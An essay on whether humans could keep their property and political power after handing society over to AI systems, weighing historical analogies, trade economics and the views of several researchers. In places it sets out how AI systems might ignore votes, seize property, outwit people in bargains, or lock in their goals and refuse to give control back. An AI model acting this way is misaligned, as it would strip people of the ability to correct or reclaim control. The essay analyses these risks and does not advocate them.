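The old can also protect themselves by voting. If a country's voters are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 80, those over 65 make up 24% of them. If 70% of the over-65s vote but only 50% of younger people do, the over-65s cast about 31% of the votes, and a party that cuts pensions will probably lose. Many younger voters would also oppose the cut, since they might have to support their own parents.

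Humans would start in a stronger position than pensioners, because today they have all the votes and AI systems have none. But a vote protects people only if officials, police and soldiers act on the result. If AI systems did most of those jobs, an election would protect humans only as long as those systems obeyed the result, so votes would add little to the protection the law already provides.

Gradual handover protects the old in a different way. The furniture maker's founder watched his daughter work for twenty years before she ran the firm, and he kept a majority of the shares until he died. If she had stolen from him at thirty, he could have dismissed her or left the firm to someone else.

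People could hand over to AI systems gradually too, and Assadi expects them to. AI systems have an odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses, so he thinks they will work alongside humans for a long time and come to depend on human property law. A software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could prevent this. In a model he takes from Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whether one happens depends on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress keeps accelerating if the number is above one and fizzles out if it is below one. Assadi thinks the number is about as likely as not to have been above one recently. But he gives an explosion only a 5% to 10% chance, because he thinks the supply of chips and new data could not keep up.

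He published that estimate before METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The speed-up is far from an explosion, but it is a reason to think a short handover more likely. A founder who had known his daughter for only six months would have much less reason to trust her with the firm.

### Who would enforce human property rights

A right recognised by a court gives little protection if those who control the armed forces ignore it. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States, a written constitution and a newspaper, and in 1832 the Supreme Court upheld their rights against the state of Georgia. President Andrew Jackson's government did not enforce the ruling. In 1838 soldiers drove most of the Cherokee west, and several thousand people died.

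Assadi thinks removing the Cherokee was a mistake even for the government, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust the government's offers and made the wars against them costlier. Even if he is right, that did not help the Cherokee. Humans who relied on AI systems to see that robbing them would be unwise could likewise lose everything if those systems judged badly. Settlers' property also remained secure after the removal, which is another reason to doubt that robbing one group always frightens everyone else.

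In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), Kulveit criticizes economists for assuming that property rights will survive. In practice, he says, a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or company. It holds because the state has force, the ability to detect violations and the will to punish them. If AI systems ran the database, the police and the courts, all three would depend on those systems.

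Kulveit also describes how people could lose property without anyone breaking the law. Someone could talk a five-year-old who owns a house into swapping it for a bicycle, so the law doesn't let the child make that bargain. AI systems might outwit adults just as easily. He suggests that people may need similar protection, but a government that decides which bargains adults may make also takes away some of their control.

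AI systems may also need law less than people do. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 University of Oxford lecture on practical ethics and law, traced the value of law to human limits. People can handle only so much information, favour their friends, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law.

Assadi answers that even perfectly rational agents can fail to cooperate. They may hide what they know to bargain better, and they can't always prove that they will keep a promise. They could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce their agreements, but one side might hide a back door in it. These problems are a good reason to expect AI systems to want some kind of law. They could still want one that didn't protect humans, just as human law protects farmers' property but lets them slaughter their cows.

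### Whether humans would have anything to sell

People would be safer if AI systems needed something from them. Muehlhauser and Salamon warned that machines could produce better versions of anything humans offered, but being worse at everything wouldn't by itself stop humans from trading with machines.

Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or repair 10 chairs in an hour, while a carpenter can write one report or repair one chair. The carpenter has what economists call a comparative advantage in repairing chairs, because she gives up only one report for each chair, while the AI gives up 10. Both gain if the AI gives her 5 reports for each chair she repairs. The AI can spend an hour writing 100 reports, trade 50 of them for ten repaired chairs, and keep the other 50. If it spent the hour repairing the chairs itself, it would have no reports.

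The carpenter keeps this work only while AI labour is scarce. If anyone can run another copy of the AI, one copy can write reports while another repairs chairs. If a copy does a day's human work for $2, no employer will pay a person more than about $2 for that day. If food and shelter cost $5 a day, she is $3 short each day. She still has a comparative advantage in something, and someone may still hire her, but she can't live on the wage.

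Something similar happened to horses. The United States had more than twenty million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960. A horse could still pull a cart, but for most jobs its work was no longer worth the cost of its feed.

Whether the carpenter can live on a wage also depends on the cost of living. If AI reduced that cost to $1 a day, the carpenter could live on a wage of $2 a day and save the other dollar. But food and housing require land and energy, which data centres also need, so the cost of living may fall more slowly than the price of mental work.

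Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib are more hopeful about trade. In episode 44 of AXRP (2025), Salib argues that AI systems would have less reason to attack humanity if they could make contracts, own property and sue. Their proposal assumes that AI systems would want to hire humans, for example to maintain data centres. A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether capable systems with property rights would soon own everything. Goldstein and Salib replied that much depends on whether humans keep an advantage in producing some goods. They also pointed to "cost disease", in which things that machines can't make more cheaply, such as live string quartet performances, take a growing share of spending. This could keep some musicians employed, but unless AI systems also came to enjoy live music, the musicians' customers would mostly be other humans, who would need an income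 from somewhere.

Humans could also bargain by offering not to fight or sabotage AI systems. Assadi points out that insurgents often inflict heavy losses on much stronger armies, so AI systems might prefer to let people keep their property. Filan adds that people could destroy more if AI systems owned more valuable things, though the systems might also be much better at guarding them. Humans would lose this bargaining power once AI systems could prevent sabotage, whereas an employer continues to need a good worker.

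### Living on property

A person who can't earn a living can still live on savings, as retirees do. Living on $5 a day takes $1,825 a year, which requires $36,500 of capital at a 5% return. If she also earns $2 a day, she needs $21,900 of capital. More than half of the world's adults own less than that.

Hanson argues in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* that people who owned other assets would do well enough even if AI systems freed themselves and kept their own wages. Like Davidson, he expects those wages to stay near the cost of running the systems, so humans would lose little by no longer owning the AI systems. He also expects people who own no AI-related assets, almost everyone today, to fall behind those who own some.

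If AI replaced human labour, people without savings would depend on relatives, charity or the government. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that such AI would also reduce society's incentive to care about people and make those already in power harder to remove. A widow's pension is safe partly because the government needs workers who expect to receive a pension themselves, so a government that needed no workers would have one less reason to pay her.

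### Aristocrats, colonised peoples and oil states

Several groups in history have lost power but kept their wealth for a time. Assadi notes that some Indian royal houses held their lands through British rule until 1948. Independent India then promised the princes annual payments and guaranteed them in its 1950 constitution. In 1971 Parliament amended the constitution to abolish the payments. The guarantee lasted only 21 years because the princes no longer had the power to defend it.

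The Russian nobility had even less time. War Communism was an economic disaster, but when Lenin retreated from it and allowed private trade again, new traders benefited and the nobles did not get their estates back. So even if AI systems found that they needed secure property, they would not have to return ours.

A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* thinks present owners could do well, because companies may get AI to follow written rules that include obeying the law, and the rich people and officials in charge have strong reasons to preserve money. Another commenter replied that new technology often brings new elites, as when industrial capitalists replaced the aristocracy. Such cases show that wealth can outlast power by decades. But aristocrats could join the new elite through marriage, education or business, and their fellow citizens still recognised them as human.

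Colonised peoples often lost both power and property. AI Impacts observes that stronger countries today do not wipe out weaker ones, and that most colonies eventually regained their independence. In the colonies that did, the colonised people usually far outnumbered their rulers and did most of the work. British officials could not have run India without Indian clerks, soldiers and railwaymen, so Indians could make British rule unworkable. Humans could not do the same to AI systems that did their own work and could copy themselves.

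Tasmania is the worst case that Assadi discusses. Its people had lived in isolation for about 12,000 years when the British arrived around 1800. Settlers killed many of them, and the colonial government sent most of the survivors to a small island, where the majority soon died. The Tasmanians lost nearly all their land, though their descendants still live today. Assadi thinks that the technology gap was unusually wide and that the settlers found no authority to negotiate with. He concludes that AI systems are most likely to rob humans if a powerful AI society appears suddenly and shares no institutions with them. The Cherokee case is harder to reconcile with his view, because the Cherokee had adopted many of the settlers' institutions and still lost their land.

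States that live on oil revenue are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because their rulers stay rich without a productive population. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after companies found oil there in the 1990s, but most of its people remained poor. Its government neglected them without driving them from their homes. This suggests people nobody needs may suffer relative disempowerment long before the absolute kind. But the rulers of oil states still rely on human soldiers and relatives, and they gain little by seizing a poor family's home, while a machine economy that could use any piece of land might gain more.

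### Whether people could take control back

When a human generation makes a terrible mistake, its successors can undo it. Even the most secure dictator eventually leaves his office to someone else. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for nearly forty years, until he died in 1975, and Spaniards approved a democratic constitution three years later.

Suppose each new generation has a 30% chance of correcting a bad arrangement it inherits. The chance that the arrangement survives four generations, or about a century, is then 24% (0.7⁴). If each generation has only a 1% chance of correcting it, the chance that it survives is 96%. A handover to AI could lower the chance of correction like this, because an AI ruler would not grow old. Its operators or the system itself could keep its goals the same for centuries by storing copies in many places and comparing each new version with the original.

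Copying could help people too. A developer who keeps an earlier model can go back to it if the new one turns out badly, whereas a country can't bring back a dead king. Preservation therefore makes a handover easier to reverse as long as people can choose which version runs. It makes the handover harder to reverse once they have lost that power.

AI rule might not be stable either, because systems could compete, replace one another and change their values faster than people ever have. But that would not give control back to humans. A baby born today has no power, but in thirty or forty years she may be a judge or a minister, because the people who hold those offices retire and die. If AI systems held those offices and other AI systems succeeded them, new generations of humans would never come to govern.

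People could improve their chances of reversing a handover by making it temporary. A city might let an AI system run its water supply for five years but require a human team to run it for one month each year. The city would then still have people who knew how to take over when the contract ended. The exercise would cost money, so a rival city that skipped it would have cheaper water. The arrangement would also work only if the system gave up control on the agreed date.

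### Losing control while still alive

Hanson is right that no generation controls what happens after its death. A woman who died in 1900 has no say in the laws of 2026, and few people think anyone has wronged her. She can't suffer under those laws, and nobody could have asked for her consent. But if AI systems took over in twenty years, people still alive then would have to live under rules they couldn't change or escape, and they might have objected beforehand.

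However, many living people already have little influence. A retired miner of eighty-five may dislike nearly everything that has happened to his country since 1980, and most of us accept this as fair. But he had his turn as a voter and a worker, and he can still cast a vote that counts as much as anyone else's. A thirty-year-old who lost control to AI might never have her turn, and she would have an equal vote only if the AI systems chose to give her one.

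If one person among a hundred million voters lost her vote, she would lose almost nothing, because one vote can hardly change an election and others with similar interests could still defend her. If all humans lost the vote together, she would lose that protection too. In this respect she would be worse off than a child or a foreigner today, who can't vote but often has relatives or a government to speak for them.

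People could agree to a handover, and those who understood and agreed to it would have much less to complain about. But if it were permanent, it would also bind humans born centuries later. Every generation makes choices for people who can't yet consent, such as where to build cities and which forests to clear. Later generations can usually change at least the laws they inherit, but a permanent handover would take that power from all of them.
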